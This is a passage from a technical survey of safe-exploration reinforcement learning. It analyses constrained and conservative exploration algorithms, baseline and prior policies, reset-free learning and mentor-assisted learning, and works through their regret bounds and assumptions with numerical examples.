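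The algorithm also requires every episode to reach the goal within $T_{\max}$ steps, whatever the policy. Mazumdar and colleagues derive this limit from the assumption that every episode ends eventually, but it doesn't follow. A car that stalls with probability 0.5 at every step will arrive eventually, but no fixed number of steps is always enough. The limit is therefore an extra assumption, and it excludes any task in which the agent can stand still.

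With high probability, every policy that pSRL uses respects the limit, and its regret is of order

$$\frac{1}{p - p^s}\, S \sqrt{A\, T_{\max}^3 K}$$

where $p^s$ is the baseline's probability of entering an unsafe state. As with the other algorithms, the bound grows as the slack shrinks.

pSRL also has a practical weakness. The solution of a linear program lies at a corner of the set of allowed solutions, so a tiny change in the estimates can make it jump to a different corner. The policy can then change abruptly from one episode to the next. The main algorithm, ER-pSRL, adds an entropy term, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several actions. The solution then changes smoothly with the data, and the agent explores more.

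According to Mazumdar and colleagues, the entropy term also removes the factor 1/(p − $p^s$) from the regret bound, so the bound stays stable even when the baseline is close to the limit. This can be true only for very long runs. ER-pSRL has the same allowed solutions as pSRL, so it falls back on the baseline in the same circumstances. If no policy is safer than the baseline, the learner can't leave it until its estimation error is smaller than the slack p − $p^s$, which takes on the order of 1/(p − $p^s$)² episodes. With a slack of 0.001, that is about a million episodes at the baseline's performance. The weight of the entropy term also contains 1/(p − $p^s$), so a small slack makes the algorithm favour random-looking policies very strongly.

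The only experiment uses five states and two actions. The limit is p = 0.5, so the best allowed policy enters the unsafe state in half of all episodes. It reaches exactly that rate by choosing its first action at random, with probabilities of 0.46 and 0.54. Averaged over five runs, ER-pSRL had lower total regret than pSRL and much smaller fluctuations between episodes, and both stayed within the limit throughout. ER-pSRL did better still when it was given the list of states next to the unsafe one, because its baseline then had to be cautious only in those states.

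The experiment supports the claim about smoother learning but doesn't test the claim about slack. The baseline enters the unsafe state in only about one episode in ten, so the slack is about 0.4 and the new bound removes a factor of only about 2.5. The unsafe state also ends the episode, so the more general setting remains untested.

### How far this is from a neural network

Critics often object that this kind of theory has enormous constants and that its algorithms work only for small tables. For example, with a slack of 0.1 on the largest Racetrack map, the OptPess-LP bound drops below the trivial limit of HK only after about $10^{27}$ episodes, compared with 270 million for the best unconstrained bound.

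Loose regret bounds are often harmless, since an algorithm can perform far better than anyone can prove. But OptPess-LP uses its wide confidence intervals to decide what to do. In the toy problem with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, it must follow the baseline until the total added to the baseline's estimated cost falls below half the slack:

$$H (1 + HS) \sqrt{\frac{Z}{N}} < \frac{\tau - c_0}{2}$$

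With a slack of 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a planned run of 100 billion episodes, Z is about 39. The learner must follow the baseline for about 16 billion episodes before trying anything else, even if the baseline always takes the same route. By comparison, RARE's agents train for 100,000 episodes. Narrowing the intervals by hand would make the algorithm learn much faster, but the proof of zero violation would no longer apply.

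The guarantee requires so much data because the learner must establish that a policy is safe before using it. Because a crash in a simulator does no harm, DSMC can run a policy to measure its success rate from one state, which takes 738 simulated drives regardless of the number of states. OptPess-LP has to predict a policy's crash rate before running it, using separate estimates for every state and action. If the agent can practise in a good simulator, there is little reason to require this guarantee during training.

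Liu and colleagues accept a larger regret bound than earlier algorithms had in exchange for zero or bounded violation, which they consider extremely important in many critical applications. Their second algorithm avoids the linear program, and they suggest extending the approach to model-free methods such as deep Q-learning, which learn values without estimating transition probabilities. The lower bounds of Xiong and colleagues show that better proofs alone can't remove the dependence on the number of states when the states have nothing in common. Mazumdar and colleagues plan to use function approximation for large or continuous state spaces and to speed up their optimisation with the Sinkhorn algorithm, a fast method for similar problems with an entropy term.

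Shi and colleagues go furthest, because their bound depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. But it requires those features in advance, and the dangers must depend on them linearly. A neural network learns its own features and keeps changing them during training, so visits from early episodes no longer reliably indicate how uncertain the current estimate is. Without a valid measure of that uncertainty, the learner can't determine how much of a better but riskier policy it can safely mix in.

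## Never doing worse than a known safe policy

Many organisations that might use reinforcement learning already have a policy that works reasonably well, such as a hospital's treatment guidelines or a shop's rule for reordering stock. Conservative exploration uses this baseline policy as its standard of safety. The learner may try new things only while its expected reward stays above a share 1 − α of the baseline's. The idea comes from *Conservative Bandits* (2016), which treats a simpler problem where a business has to keep up its revenue while making repeated choices that don't change the state of the world. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to Markov decision processes.

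### Saving up for exploration

Garcelon and colleagues apply the limit to the running total. After every episode k, the policies used so far must satisfy

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} V(\pi_j) \ge (1-\alpha)\, k\, V(\pi_b)$$

where $V(\pi_j)$ is the expected reward of the policy in episode j and $V(\pi_b)$ that of the baseline. Suppose the baseline earns 1 per episode and α is 0.1. After nine baseline episodes, the learner has earned 9. If it then spends a tenth episode on an experiment that earns nothing, the total is still 9, which is exactly the required 0.9 × 10. Nine baseline episodes therefore pay for one worthless one. With α = 0.01, it takes 99.

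The rule compares expected rewards because bad luck would sometimes make even the optimal policy break a rule about actual rewards.

Before each episode, the learner computes an optimistic policy and a pessimistic estimate of its reward. If the total reward would stay high enough even on this estimate, the learner uses the optimistic policy. Otherwise, it uses the baseline. Garcelon and colleagues prove that the number of baseline episodes grows only with the logarithm of the training time, so regret still grows with the square root of that time.

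Tasks without episodes are harder because, after an experiment, the learner may be in a state that the baseline would never have entered, and switching back to the baseline doesn't immediately restore its usual reward. For these tasks, the bound allows the number of baseline steps to grow with the square root of the training time.

Garcelon and colleagues tested the method on a simulated shop that decides each month how many items to order. The baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. Their algorithm never broke the rule, whereas the same algorithm without the rule often broke it in the first 15,000 of 70,000 steps. At first, though, their algorithm could only follow the baseline, and this phase lasted longer when α was smaller.

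### A limit on every episode

The budget can also accumulate. After 900 baseline episodes, the learner in the example may run 100 worthless ones in a row. That may be acceptable for a shop, but if each episode is a different patient's treatment, good results for the first 900 patients don't help the next 100.

A stricter rule applies the limit to each episode separately. In the example, every episode must have an expected reward of at least 0.9, so the learner may choose the worthless policy with a probability of at most 10%. Both rules allow one worthless episode in ten on average, but under the stricter rule no patient faces more than a 10% risk of getting the worthless policy. The learner can't use surplus reward from earlier episodes to offset later exploration, so it needs another way to explore.

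Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, solve this with an algorithm called StepMix. Before each episode, StepMix computes an optimistic policy and builds a series of candidate policies, each of which follows the baseline for a different number of steps before switching to the optimistic policy. It estimates each candidate's reward pessimistically and looks for the one with the fewest baseline steps that still meets the threshold.

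Suppose that an episode has three steps, the baseline earns 1 and the threshold is 0.9:

| Baseline steps | Optimistic steps | Pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.40 |

The candidate with two baseline steps passes, and the one with a single baseline step fails. They differ only in the second step, so StepMix mixes them there. It takes the optimistic action in that step with probability

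$$\rho = \frac{0.95 - 0.90}{0.95 - 0.80} = \frac{1}{3}$$

which brings the pessimistic estimate down to exactly 0.9. If even the pure baseline fails the test because there is too little data, StepMix follows the baseline. If the fully optimistic policy passes, StepMix uses it without any mixing.

The agent therefore tends to explore at the end of the episode first, when little reward is left to lose, and to explore earlier steps as its estimates improve.

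A simpler variant, EpsMix, chooses between the baseline and the optimistic policy by a weighted coin toss before each episode. It has the same regret bound, but the limit holds only on average over the toss, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

### Why safety adds a fixed cost

Let g be the gap between the optimal policy's reward and the baseline's, and m the margin between the baseline's reward and the threshold. With high probability, StepMix meets the threshold in every episode, and its regret is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

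$$\sqrt{H^3 S A K} + H^3 S^2 A + H^3 S A\, g\left(\frac{1}{m^2} + \frac{S}{m}\right)$$

The first term is the best possible regret without any safety rule. The safety rule adds only the last term, which doesn't grow with the number of episodes K.

For OptPess-LP, by contrast, the whole bound is divided by the slack under the safety limit. The difference comes from where the best policy lies. When safety is a separate cost, the best allowed policy often sits right at the limit, because earning more reward requires more risk. Any remaining uncertainty about its cost then forces the learner to choose a more cautious policy, and this uncertainty never quite disappears. In conservative exploration, reward and safety are the same quantity. The best policy earns at least as much as the baseline, so it is at least m above the threshold. Once the learner's estimates are accurate to within about m,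 which takes on the order of 1/m² episodes, the optimistic policy passes the test and the rule no longer restricts the learner. Until then, the learner loses roughly g per episode.

The safety term can be large even though it is fixed. In the toy problem with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, with a gap of 1 and a margin of 0.1, it is 4 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The learner would lose as much by following the baseline for 4 million episodes. The ordinary term √(H³SAK) reaches that size only after 800 million episodes. This is still far better than the bound for OptPess-LP, which is about 3,200 times the ordinary term at every length of training.

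No algorithm can avoid the safety term entirely. Earlier work that Li and colleagues cite proved a lower bound of order

$$\sqrt{H^3 S A K} + \frac{H^3 S A\, g}{m(m+g)}$$

for the cumulative rule. It also applies to the stricter rule, since a learner that meets the limit in every episode also meets it in total. Li and colleagues say that their safety term matches this one up to a constant. That is generous. The part with 1/m² is larger by a factor of 1 + g/m, which is 11 in the toy problem, and the part with S/m has no counterpart in the lower bound.

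The experiments use tiny random environments. In the first, which has five states, five actions and three steps, StepMix and EpsMix both reached the optimal policy without a violation, while an unconstrained learner broke the limit in its early episodes. The second, which has four states and two actions, was used to compare them with OptPess-LP and its successor DOPE. DOPE was the first to stop following the baseline but had much higher regret than StepMix and EpsMix. OptPess-LP followed the baseline throughout, as expected from its very wide confidence intervals.

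### Overriding the learner and stitching episodes together

Even a limit on each episode's total lets good steps make up for bad ones. *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) rules this out too. It also replaces the fixed baseline with one that the algorithm recalculates after every episode, using pessimistic estimates from all the data so far. For example, a learner that has discovered a good treatment is no longer allowed to give a patient a much worse one.

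At each step, the algorithm compares the return the baseline would earn from the current state with the return the baseline would earn if the learner first took its chosen action. Any loss adds to a deficit, and gains don't reduce it. The deficit must not exceed a budget η within an episode. An exploring learner acts until a cautious estimate of the deficit passes η/2, and then the baseline takes over for the rest of the episode.

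On its own, this override would leave the later parts of the task unexplored, because the learner would use up its budget near the start of every episode. Xu and colleagues therefore record the state where the override happened. In the next episode, the baseline acts until it reaches that state again, and the learner then resumes exploring. If the learner explores for four steps of a ten-step episode and then for six steps of the next, the two parts form one complete episode of exploration. This works because of the Markov property, which also makes state restoration valid, but the method waits for the baseline to reach the recorded state by chance instead of restoring it.

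The proof needs two assumptions:

- Every policy gets from any state to any other within half an episode on average. Otherwise the algorithm might wait forever.
- No single action costs more than η/2, whatever policy follows it. Otherwise the first exploratory step could already break the limit.

The assumptions in *Mind the Gap*, a workshop version of the same work, are very restrictive for safety because they exclude severe or irreversible accidents, though the paper calls them reasonable. On Racetrack, a car that only brakes never reaches the goal, and one wrong acceleration can make a crash certain.

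Under these assumptions, safety multiplies the regret by a factor that doesn't depend on the length of training. Xu and colleagues call this factor negligible, but with the published constants, η = 1 and a million episodes, the safety term in the toy problem is more than 3,000 times as large as the term for ordinary learning. The real factor may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't show that it is negligible.

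The experiments are more encouraging. On a sepsis treatment task built from hospital records, the algorithm learned about as fast as both an unrestricted learner and a learner under the cumulative rule. It occasionally broke the limit, but far less often than either of them.

In a simulation of HIV treatment, Xu and colleagues used neural networks and resumed exploration in states that only approximately matched the recorded one. The algorithm's best return was between 3.72 and 3.84 million, depending on the budget. Ordinary Q-learning reached 3.82 million with many more violations, and a conservative learner that took no exploratory risks reached 3.75 million. Given the reported errors of 0.03 to 0.09 million, these returns are too close to show that exploration helped.

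### SOOPER: handing control to a cautious policy

The guarantees for StepMix and stitching all apply to problems whose states and actions fit in a small table. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a safe baseline to robots with continuous states and actions. The algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy, called the prior, which engineers train on recorded data or in an imperfect simulator. Safety is again measured by a separate cost, with a limit d on its expected total per episode.

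SOOPER also learns a model that predicts the next state, using several neural networks. Where their predictions disagree, the model is uncertain. From this model, it calculates a pessimistic cost $\bar{Q}(s, a)$ for taking action a in state s and following the prior from then on. This estimate counts uncertainty as an extra cost. At each step t, the learner's action goes ahead only if

$$C_t + \gamma^t\, \bar{Q}(s_t, a_t) < d$$

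where $C_t$ is the discounted cost so far in the episode. Otherwise the prior chooses the action.

Suppose the limit is 5, the car has already incurred a cost of 2, and there is no discounting. If a fast turn followed by the prior could add a cost of 4, the total could reach 6, so the prior takes over. A gentler turn with an estimate of 2.5 is allowed. After more drives through the bend, the estimate for the fast turn might fall to 2.8, and the learner could then take it. The rule keeps the expected cost within the limit because every allowed action leaves enough of the limit for the prior to finish the episode.

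The learner does most of its practice inside the learned model, where crashes do no harm. A simulated episode ends as soon as the prior would take over, and the learner receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that the prior would still have earned. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the prior whenever it can do better itself. This turns the constrained problem into one that standard deep reinforcement learning can handle. Without these early endings, the learner kept incurring high costs in two test tasks, because it could not learn from its training which actions would trigger the prior.

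The learner also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain states. At first, the best policy may look too dangerous only because the model's predictions for it are uncertain. Data from nearby states reduces the uncertainty, and more policies then pass the safety test.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER respects the cost limit in every episode, and that its regret over N episodes is of order

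$$\Gamma^{7/2} \sqrt{N}$$

Here Γ measures how much information the agent can gain about the environment in about N log N steps. SOOPER's bound covers the whole run. Earlier methods for such tasks guaranteed only a good final policy, so they could perform arbitrarily badly while exploring.

But the average regret per episode shrinks to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N. It does for very smooth dynamics, but not for all the dynamics that the assumptions allow. The theorem also requires that small changes in state or action have only small effects, which fails when a small change decides whether a car hits a wall or just misses it. It also assumes that the model's uncertainty estimates are valid. Wendl and colleagues found the disagreement between their neural networks reliable in experiments, but did not prove that it is.

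### SOOPER on benchmarks and on a real car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a walking robot, a pole on a cart and a race car. They trained each prior on a version of the task with different physics, such as another pole length, and then continued training on the correct version. The comparison included SAILR, which also falls back on a backup policy, and two standard methods for constrained problems. All the methods started from the same priors, with five training runs each. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit in all five tasks, and its final reward was about as high as or higher than that of any other method that stayed within the limit on the same task.

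SOOPER also worked when the pole task provided only 64-by-64-pixel camera images. In another test, the prior came from 2 million recorded steps of a robot driving to a goal among obstacles. SOOPER improved on this prior without exceeding the limit and outperformed all the other methods.

The most convincing test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres while the policy chose its controls 60 times a second. The prior policy came from a simulator. Over five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward, and the measured cost stayed below the limit throughout.

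The car may still have touched a tyre. A collision counts more against the budget the faster the car is moving, so a gentle touch uses little of it. The published curves are also averages over the five runs. But the car learned on the real track, where RARE's method of deliberately practising crashes would not have been safe.

### Where the baseline comes from

All these guarantees depend on the baseline. For Garcelon and colleagues, the baseline is the policy a company already uses, and the main version of their algorithm assumes that policy's performance is known from past records. If it isn't, the learner can estimate it, but they describe their estimation method as very pessimistic.

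Li and colleagues show that StepMix can learn its baseline from recorded episodes. This requires on the order of

$$\frac{H^5 S A}{\bar{m}^2}$$

episodes, where $\bar{m}$ is half the margin by which the policy that produced the records exceeds the threshold. For the toy problem with a margin of 0.1, that is 800 million. In their five-state environment, 5,000 or 8,000 recorded episodes were enough in practice, and StepMix performed about as well as with a given baseline.

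Wendl and colleagues repeated the race-car test with a prior trained on 25,000 steps of real driving, or roughly ten minutes, and SOOPER again improved on the prior within the limit. They had collected this data with the policy from the simulator, so the test shows that SOOPER can start from recorded data, but it doesn't show that the data can be collected without a safe policy.

### A baseline that is less safe than believed

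A rule based on a share of the baseline's reward does not protect against a bad baseline. If the current policy crashes in half of all drives, a learner that does about as badly still satisfies the rule.

A fixed threshold can also fail by being set above the baseline's true return. Suppose engineers set it at 0.9 because they believe the baseline earns 1, when it earns 0.8. StepMix's pessimistic estimate for the baseline rises towards 0.8 as data accumulates but, with high probability, never reaches 0.9. If no other candidate passes, the algorithm falls back on the baseline, which breaks the limit in every episode. A baseline that always takes the same action in a given state provides no data about other actions, so the learner may never stop using it. The proof rules this out by assuming a positive margin between the baseline's return and the threshold.

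SOOPER's requirement is even stronger. From every state, the prior's expected cost must be no higher than that of the best allowed policy. This is hard to check because the prior takes over in states the learner has reached, which the prior may never have visited. Testing the prior from the usual initial states would reveal little about how it performs there. RARE could help, since it trains and evaluates a policy from archived states throughout the environment, but nobody appears to have tried this.

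Wendl and colleagues added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to controls that range from −1 to 1, although the priors had trained without disturbances. SOOPER still stayed within the limit in all five tasks and lost no performance, which they attribute to the priors already being cautious enough. The test shows that a good prior can tolerate some error in the simulator, but it doesn't show what happens when the prior itself exceeds the limit.

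### A baseline that is too cautious

Making the baseline more cautious usually slows learning. In the bound for StepMix, a baseline with a lower reward has a larger gap g to the optimum and, for a fixed threshold, a smaller margin m. Both changes increase the safety term. This matches the experiments of Li and colleagues, in which both of their algorithms took longer to reach the optimal policy when the threshold was higher, and a better baseline improved performance throughout training.

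A cautious prior also has an advantage in SOOPER, because its low expected cost leaves more of the budget for exploration. Wendl and colleagues trained three priors with different degrees of caution for a robot that had to avoid obstacles. The priors started with different rewards, but SOOPER reached about the same final performance from each of them without exceeding the limit.

In a test with a goal half the usual size, a robot whose backup policy only brakes stayed within the limit but learned more slowly than SOOPER, whose prior could already drive to the larger goal. The braking version also used SAILR's rule for deciding when to intervene, so the choice of backup may not explain the whole difference. But both versions that had to learn to drive from scratch, one with each kind of backup, failed to master the task within 200 episodes. A prior that can do part of the task therefore helps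 in two ways, by taking over in dangerous situations and by giving the learner a good policy to start from.

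## When earlier states cannot be restored

Most of the regret bounds so far depend on each episode starting afresh, however badly the last one ended. A small race car can learn on a real track because it can start again after every drive, but a surgical robot that cuts an artery or a spacecraft that wastes its fuel cannot return to its earlier state.

### Two worlds that look alike

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with two simple worlds. In the first, the agent earns 1 at every step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it enters what Kosoy calls a trap, a state where it earns 0 forever, whatever it does. In the second world, the actions' roles are swapped, and the agent cannot tell the two worlds apart before it acts.

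Suppose a policy takes action b first with probability p. Over T steps, it loses at least pT on average in the first world and at least (1 − p)T in the second. These two lower bounds add up to T, so in at least one world the policy loses T/2 or more on average. Over a million steps that is 500,000, while a bound that grows with √T would allow only about 1,000. After one step the agent learns which world it is in, but by then it may be too late to use that knowledge.

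Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Adding a harmless third action, such as waiting, does not solve it. If waiting earns 0.5 per step and reveals nothing, an agent that always waits also has a regret of 500,000 after a million steps in both worlds.

Any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than time must therefore rely on an assumption that excludes such pairs of worlds. One option is to assume that the agent can always get back. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, cites a regret bound of order

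$$d\,S\sqrt{A\,t}$$

for such environments, up to logarithmic factors. Here t is the number of steps, S the number of states, A the number of actions, and d the "diameter", meaning the number of steps that a policy needs on average to get from one state to any other. With 100 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 20, the bound drops below the trivial limit of t after about 16 million steps, ignoring constants. Doubling the diameter quadruples that time. A single trap makes the diameter infinite, because no policy leads out of it, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

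The other option is to work in episodes. Either the environment resets after each one, or the theorist measures regret only from the agent's current situation. Measuring regret this way hides the problem. An agent in a trap has zero regret from then on, since all its actions are equally bad, and Plaut and colleagues point out that it then counts as successful. Leike shows that Thompson sampling, which repeatedly picks a plausible model of the world at random and follows the best policy for it, eventually performs as well as the optimal policy would from the same situation. To turn this into a bound on ordinary regret, Leike has to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

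Kosoy adds that algorithms designed for low regret in this weaker sense eventually enter every trap they encounter. Deep Q-learning on Racetrack takes at least one action in twenty at random. If one of nine actions leads into a trap, the agent has about a 0.6% chance of picking it at random on each visit, and a more than 99% chance of having entered the trap after 1,000 visits. In a simulator, loading a saved state undoes any such mistake, but a physical machine needs another way to return to an earlier state.

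### A policy that learns the way back

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies that take turns. The forward policy tries to do the task, and the reset policy then tries to return the robot to its starting state, so that nobody has to put the robot back after each attempt.

The reset policy can also block actions. Its value network estimates $Q_{\text{reset}}(s, a)$, the reset policy's expected return if the robot first takes action a in state s. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, then without discounting this is the probability that the reset succeeds. Before each forward action, the program compares the estimate with a threshold $Q_{\min}$. If the estimate is too low, the robot skips the action and the reset policy takes over at once. As the reset policy improves, more states pass the test and the robot can explore further.

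A person still has to help if the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row. Eysenbach and colleagues call this a hard reset and aim to reduce how often it happens. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without making the task take longer to solve. Another grid world had two equally rewarding goals, one of which the agent could not leave, and most vetoes happened next to that goal.

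The harder tests used simulated robots. One robot had to push a puck to a target without knocking it out of reach. The method learned this task somewhat more slowly than ordinary training but eventually matched it with half as many hard resets. Another robot had to run on top of a cliff. There the method needed about a tenth as many hard resets as ordinary training and ended with a clearly higher reward, probably because the robot spent less time stuck at the bottom before being reset.

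Returning to the start can help even when no mistake is irreversible. In one task, an agent had to catch a ball in a cup. When trained without resets, it kept the ball in the cup after catching it, and so never learned to catch it reliably from below. The reset policy dropped the ball after each catch, which gave the forward policy more practice. In a peg task, the reset policy had to put the peg back into its hole. It began next to the hole and had to start from further away as it improved, much as Go-Explore moves its starting point backwards along a recorded run.

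All of this depends on $Q_{\text{reset}}$ being roughly right. If the robot stands at the edge of the cliff and the network estimates the chance of getting back at 0.6 when it is really 0.1, a threshold of 0.4 lets the robot step over. An estimate that is too low also does harm, because it blocks actions that the robot needs to practise. Both problems occurred on the puck task with a single value network, where the robot failed to learn the task and still needed many hard resets.

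Eysenbach and colleagues therefore used an ensemble of networks with different initial weights, 20 in most experiments. Suppose five networks estimate 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the threshold is 0.4. A pessimistic rule blocks the action because one estimate is below the threshold, while a rule based on the average allows it. In the grid world, the agent explored efficiently only with the most optimistic rule, which blocks an action if every estimate is below the threshold. In the robot tasks, the choice of rule made little difference, so the benefit came mostly from having several networks.

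Even with an ensemble, the robot cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state, or a similar one, and needed a hard reset, as Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge. The method therefore suits a robot that somebody can retrieve after a fall. It also treats all hard resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block off a table. The published figures are medians over only the training runs that solved the task.

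An agent may also do harm even when it can return, because the veto protects only what the reset reward measures. In the puck task, that reward measures how far the puck is from where it started. If the arm knocked over a glass on the way and then returned the puck, the reset would count as perfect.

### Pricing each rescue

*Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction* (Nguyen and Cheng, 2023) proves a bound on the number of resets. In its model, each episode begins where the last one ended. Some states, which the agent doesn't know in advance, require a person to step in. If the agent enters one, it earns no more reward in that episode, and the person moves it to a different state for the next one. The agent should perform nearly as well as π\*, the best policy that never needs a reset, and need few resets in total.

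They turn this into a game between two players. Before each episode, one player sets a price λ for a reset, which may depend on the starting state. The other picks a policy π, whose score is

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V_r(\pi) - \lambda V_c(\pi)$$

where $V_r$ is the expected reward and $V_c$ the probability of needing a reset. The policy player wants a high score and the price player a low one. Each player's regret is the amount by which it would have done better over all K episodes with some fixed choice, given what the other player did. The main theorem states that

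$$\text{Regret}(K) \le R_{\text{policy}}(\pi^*) + R_{\text{price}}(0)$$

$$\text{Resets}(K) \le R_{\text{policy}}(\pi^*) + R_{\text{price}}(\lambda^*)$$

where the brackets contain the fixed choice and λ\* is a sufficiently high price.

A single episode shows why the first line holds. Suppose π\* earns 6 and never needs a reset, while the learner's policy earns 5 and needs a reset with probability 0.1. At a price of 10 per reset, the learner's expected score is 5 − 10 × 0.1 = 4 and π\* still scores 6, so the policy player's regret is 2. The price player tries to lower the learner's score, and a price of 0 would have raised it to 5, so the price player's regret against that choice is 4 − 5 = −1. The two regrets sum to 1, which is the reward the learner lost relative to π\*.

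The second line follows from setting λ\* to 1 plus a penalty so high that no policy can beat π\* by risking a reset. The extra 1 lowers any policy's score by exactly its probability of needing a reset, so at λ\* the learner scores below π\* by at least its own probability of needing one. If the learner kept needing resets, either the policy player would have done much better with π\*, or the penalty player would have done much better with λ\*. Resets must therefore become rare when both players' regret grows more slowly than K.

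This argument requires a single policy π\* that is best from every starting state. Constrained problems usually don't have one, because the best way to use an allowance of risk depends on where the agent starts. Nguyen and Cheng avoid this problem by allowing no risk. In each state, they rule out every action that raises the probability of a later reset above the minimum. The best policy that uses only the remaining actions is then the best from every starting state that permits a policy without resets.

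For a complete algorithm, they assume:

- From every state in which an episode begins, some policy avoids a reset with certainty.
- Rewards, transition probabilities and the set of reset states are linear functions of d known features.
- The price λ\* is also a linear function of known features, with a known limit B on its size.

Regret and the number of resets are then both, up to logarithmic factors, of order

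$$(B+1)\sqrt{d^3 H^4 K}$$

with H steps per episode. The assumption about starting states excludes a person who puts the robot back in a place where it is bound to fail again. Nguyen and Cheng show that without this assumption, the number of resets can grow in proportion to K for any algorithm.

Unlike the bounds with a safety limit, this one doesn't divide by the slack, which would be zero here, but B has a similar effect. If a risky policy earns 2 more per episode than π\* and needs a reset once in a thousand episodes, the penalty for a reset must be at least 2/0.001 = 2,000 to cancel the policy's advantage, and the bound grows by the same factor. Rarer failures therefore again lead to a larger bound. Even without B, the bound for a small table with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps allows a reset in every episode until about 80 million episodes have passed.

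The learner also discovers reset states by entering them, because it underestimates the cost and overestimates the reward of unfamiliar actions. Someone must be able to rescue it each time, so the guarantee covers a walking robot that falls over but not one that falls into the sea.

### Asking someone who knows

If the agent can neither try an action safely nor undo it, it has to learn about the action some other way. Kosoy lets the agent delegate any step to an adviser, who acts in its place while it watches.

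The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, each describing a possible world and how the adviser would behave there. It picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action must be safe, because the adviser never steps into a trap. If not, the agent delegates to the adviser. It updates the probabilities after every step and drops hypotheses that become too unlikely.

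The adviser takes only action a in the first world above and only action b in the second. At the start, neither action passes the check, so the agent delegates. If the adviser takes a, the agent rules out the second world and can act alone from then on. Delegating once spares the agent a guess that would have lost half the total reward on average.

The adviser must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must take an optimal action with a probability of at least some small ε. It can otherwise perform poorly. In a task without traps, an adviser that acts at random meets both conditions, and the agent will end up performing far better than its adviser.

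Kosoy discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, which gives a planning horizon of about n = 1/(1 − γ) steps. The agent's regret is of order $n^{3/4}$, and the number of delegations is of order $n^{1/4}$. For a horizon of a million steps, these are about 32,000 and 32, ignoring constant factors. The full regret bound is much weaker because it also grows with $N^{3/2}$. With 10 hypotheses, 2 actions, ε = 0.1 and recoverable mistakes that lose about ten steps' reward, the bound is below the trivial limit only for horizons longer than about 300 million steps.

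The condition on traps is the hardest to meet in practice. If a tired surgeon advising the agent makes one fatal mistake, the agent concludes that the action was safe and may repeat it. An adviser can also violate the condition by hesitating, for example when a fire is spreading and every delay risks permanent loss.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use a list of hypotheses and allows infinitely many states. At each step the agent has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and it tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. It never observes the probabilities and learns only by asking a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current state. Regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

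A small average regret would not be enough here, because an agent with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe per step has only about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the total regret to approach zero as the planned run gets longer, while the agent asks a mentor for help in a shrinking share of steps. They first prove that this is impossible in general. Even if the mentor is perfectly safe, an agent that asks in a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

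Two conditions make it possible. The first is that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. Suppose a mentor brakes whenever the distance to the wall is below a fixed threshold, which is one of 1,000 possible values. If the agent chooses the action that most of the remaining thresholds imply, and always sees the right answer afterward, each mistake rules out at least half of those thresholds, so it makes at most nine mistakes.

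The second condition, local generalization, says that advice carries over between similar states:

$$\left| \mu(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi^m(s')) \right| \le L \lVert s - s' \rVert$$

Here μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, and L is a constant that the agent doesn't need to know. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly right for a similar 3.1 mm spot.

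The 2025 version of the algorithm uses as its default any learner that predicts the mentor's action well. At each step, the default proposes an action, and the agent finds the nearest earlier state in which it asked the mentor because the state was unfamiliar and the mentor recommended that same action. If that state is more than a distance r away, the agent asks the mentor and does what the mentor does. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. A wrong action adds at most Lr to the risk of catastrophe, because the same action was right in a state within distance r. The total added risk is therefore at most Lr times the number of mistakes. The agent also occasionally asks the mentor at random, to keep training the default.

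A smaller r makes each mistake less dangerous but makes more states count as unfamiliar. With the best choice for a run of T steps, the number of questions is of order

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

where n is the number of coordinates that describe a state. The total added risk is of order $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, up to logarithmic factors, and the share of steps with a question shrinks at the same rate. The table shows what this means if one ignores all constants.

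| Coordinates per state | Share of steps with a question, for a run of a million steps | Run needed to bring the share down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ steps |
| 4 | 25% | 10²⁰ steps |
| 20 | 72% | 10⁸⁴ steps |

The guarantee is only practical if a few numbers capture everything that matters for safety. A Racetrack state has four coordinates, but a camera image has thousands. Even with one coordinate, a mentor would need to react quickly. If an agent makes 60 decisions a second, as SOOPER's race car did, asking the mentor about 3% of them means about two questions a second.

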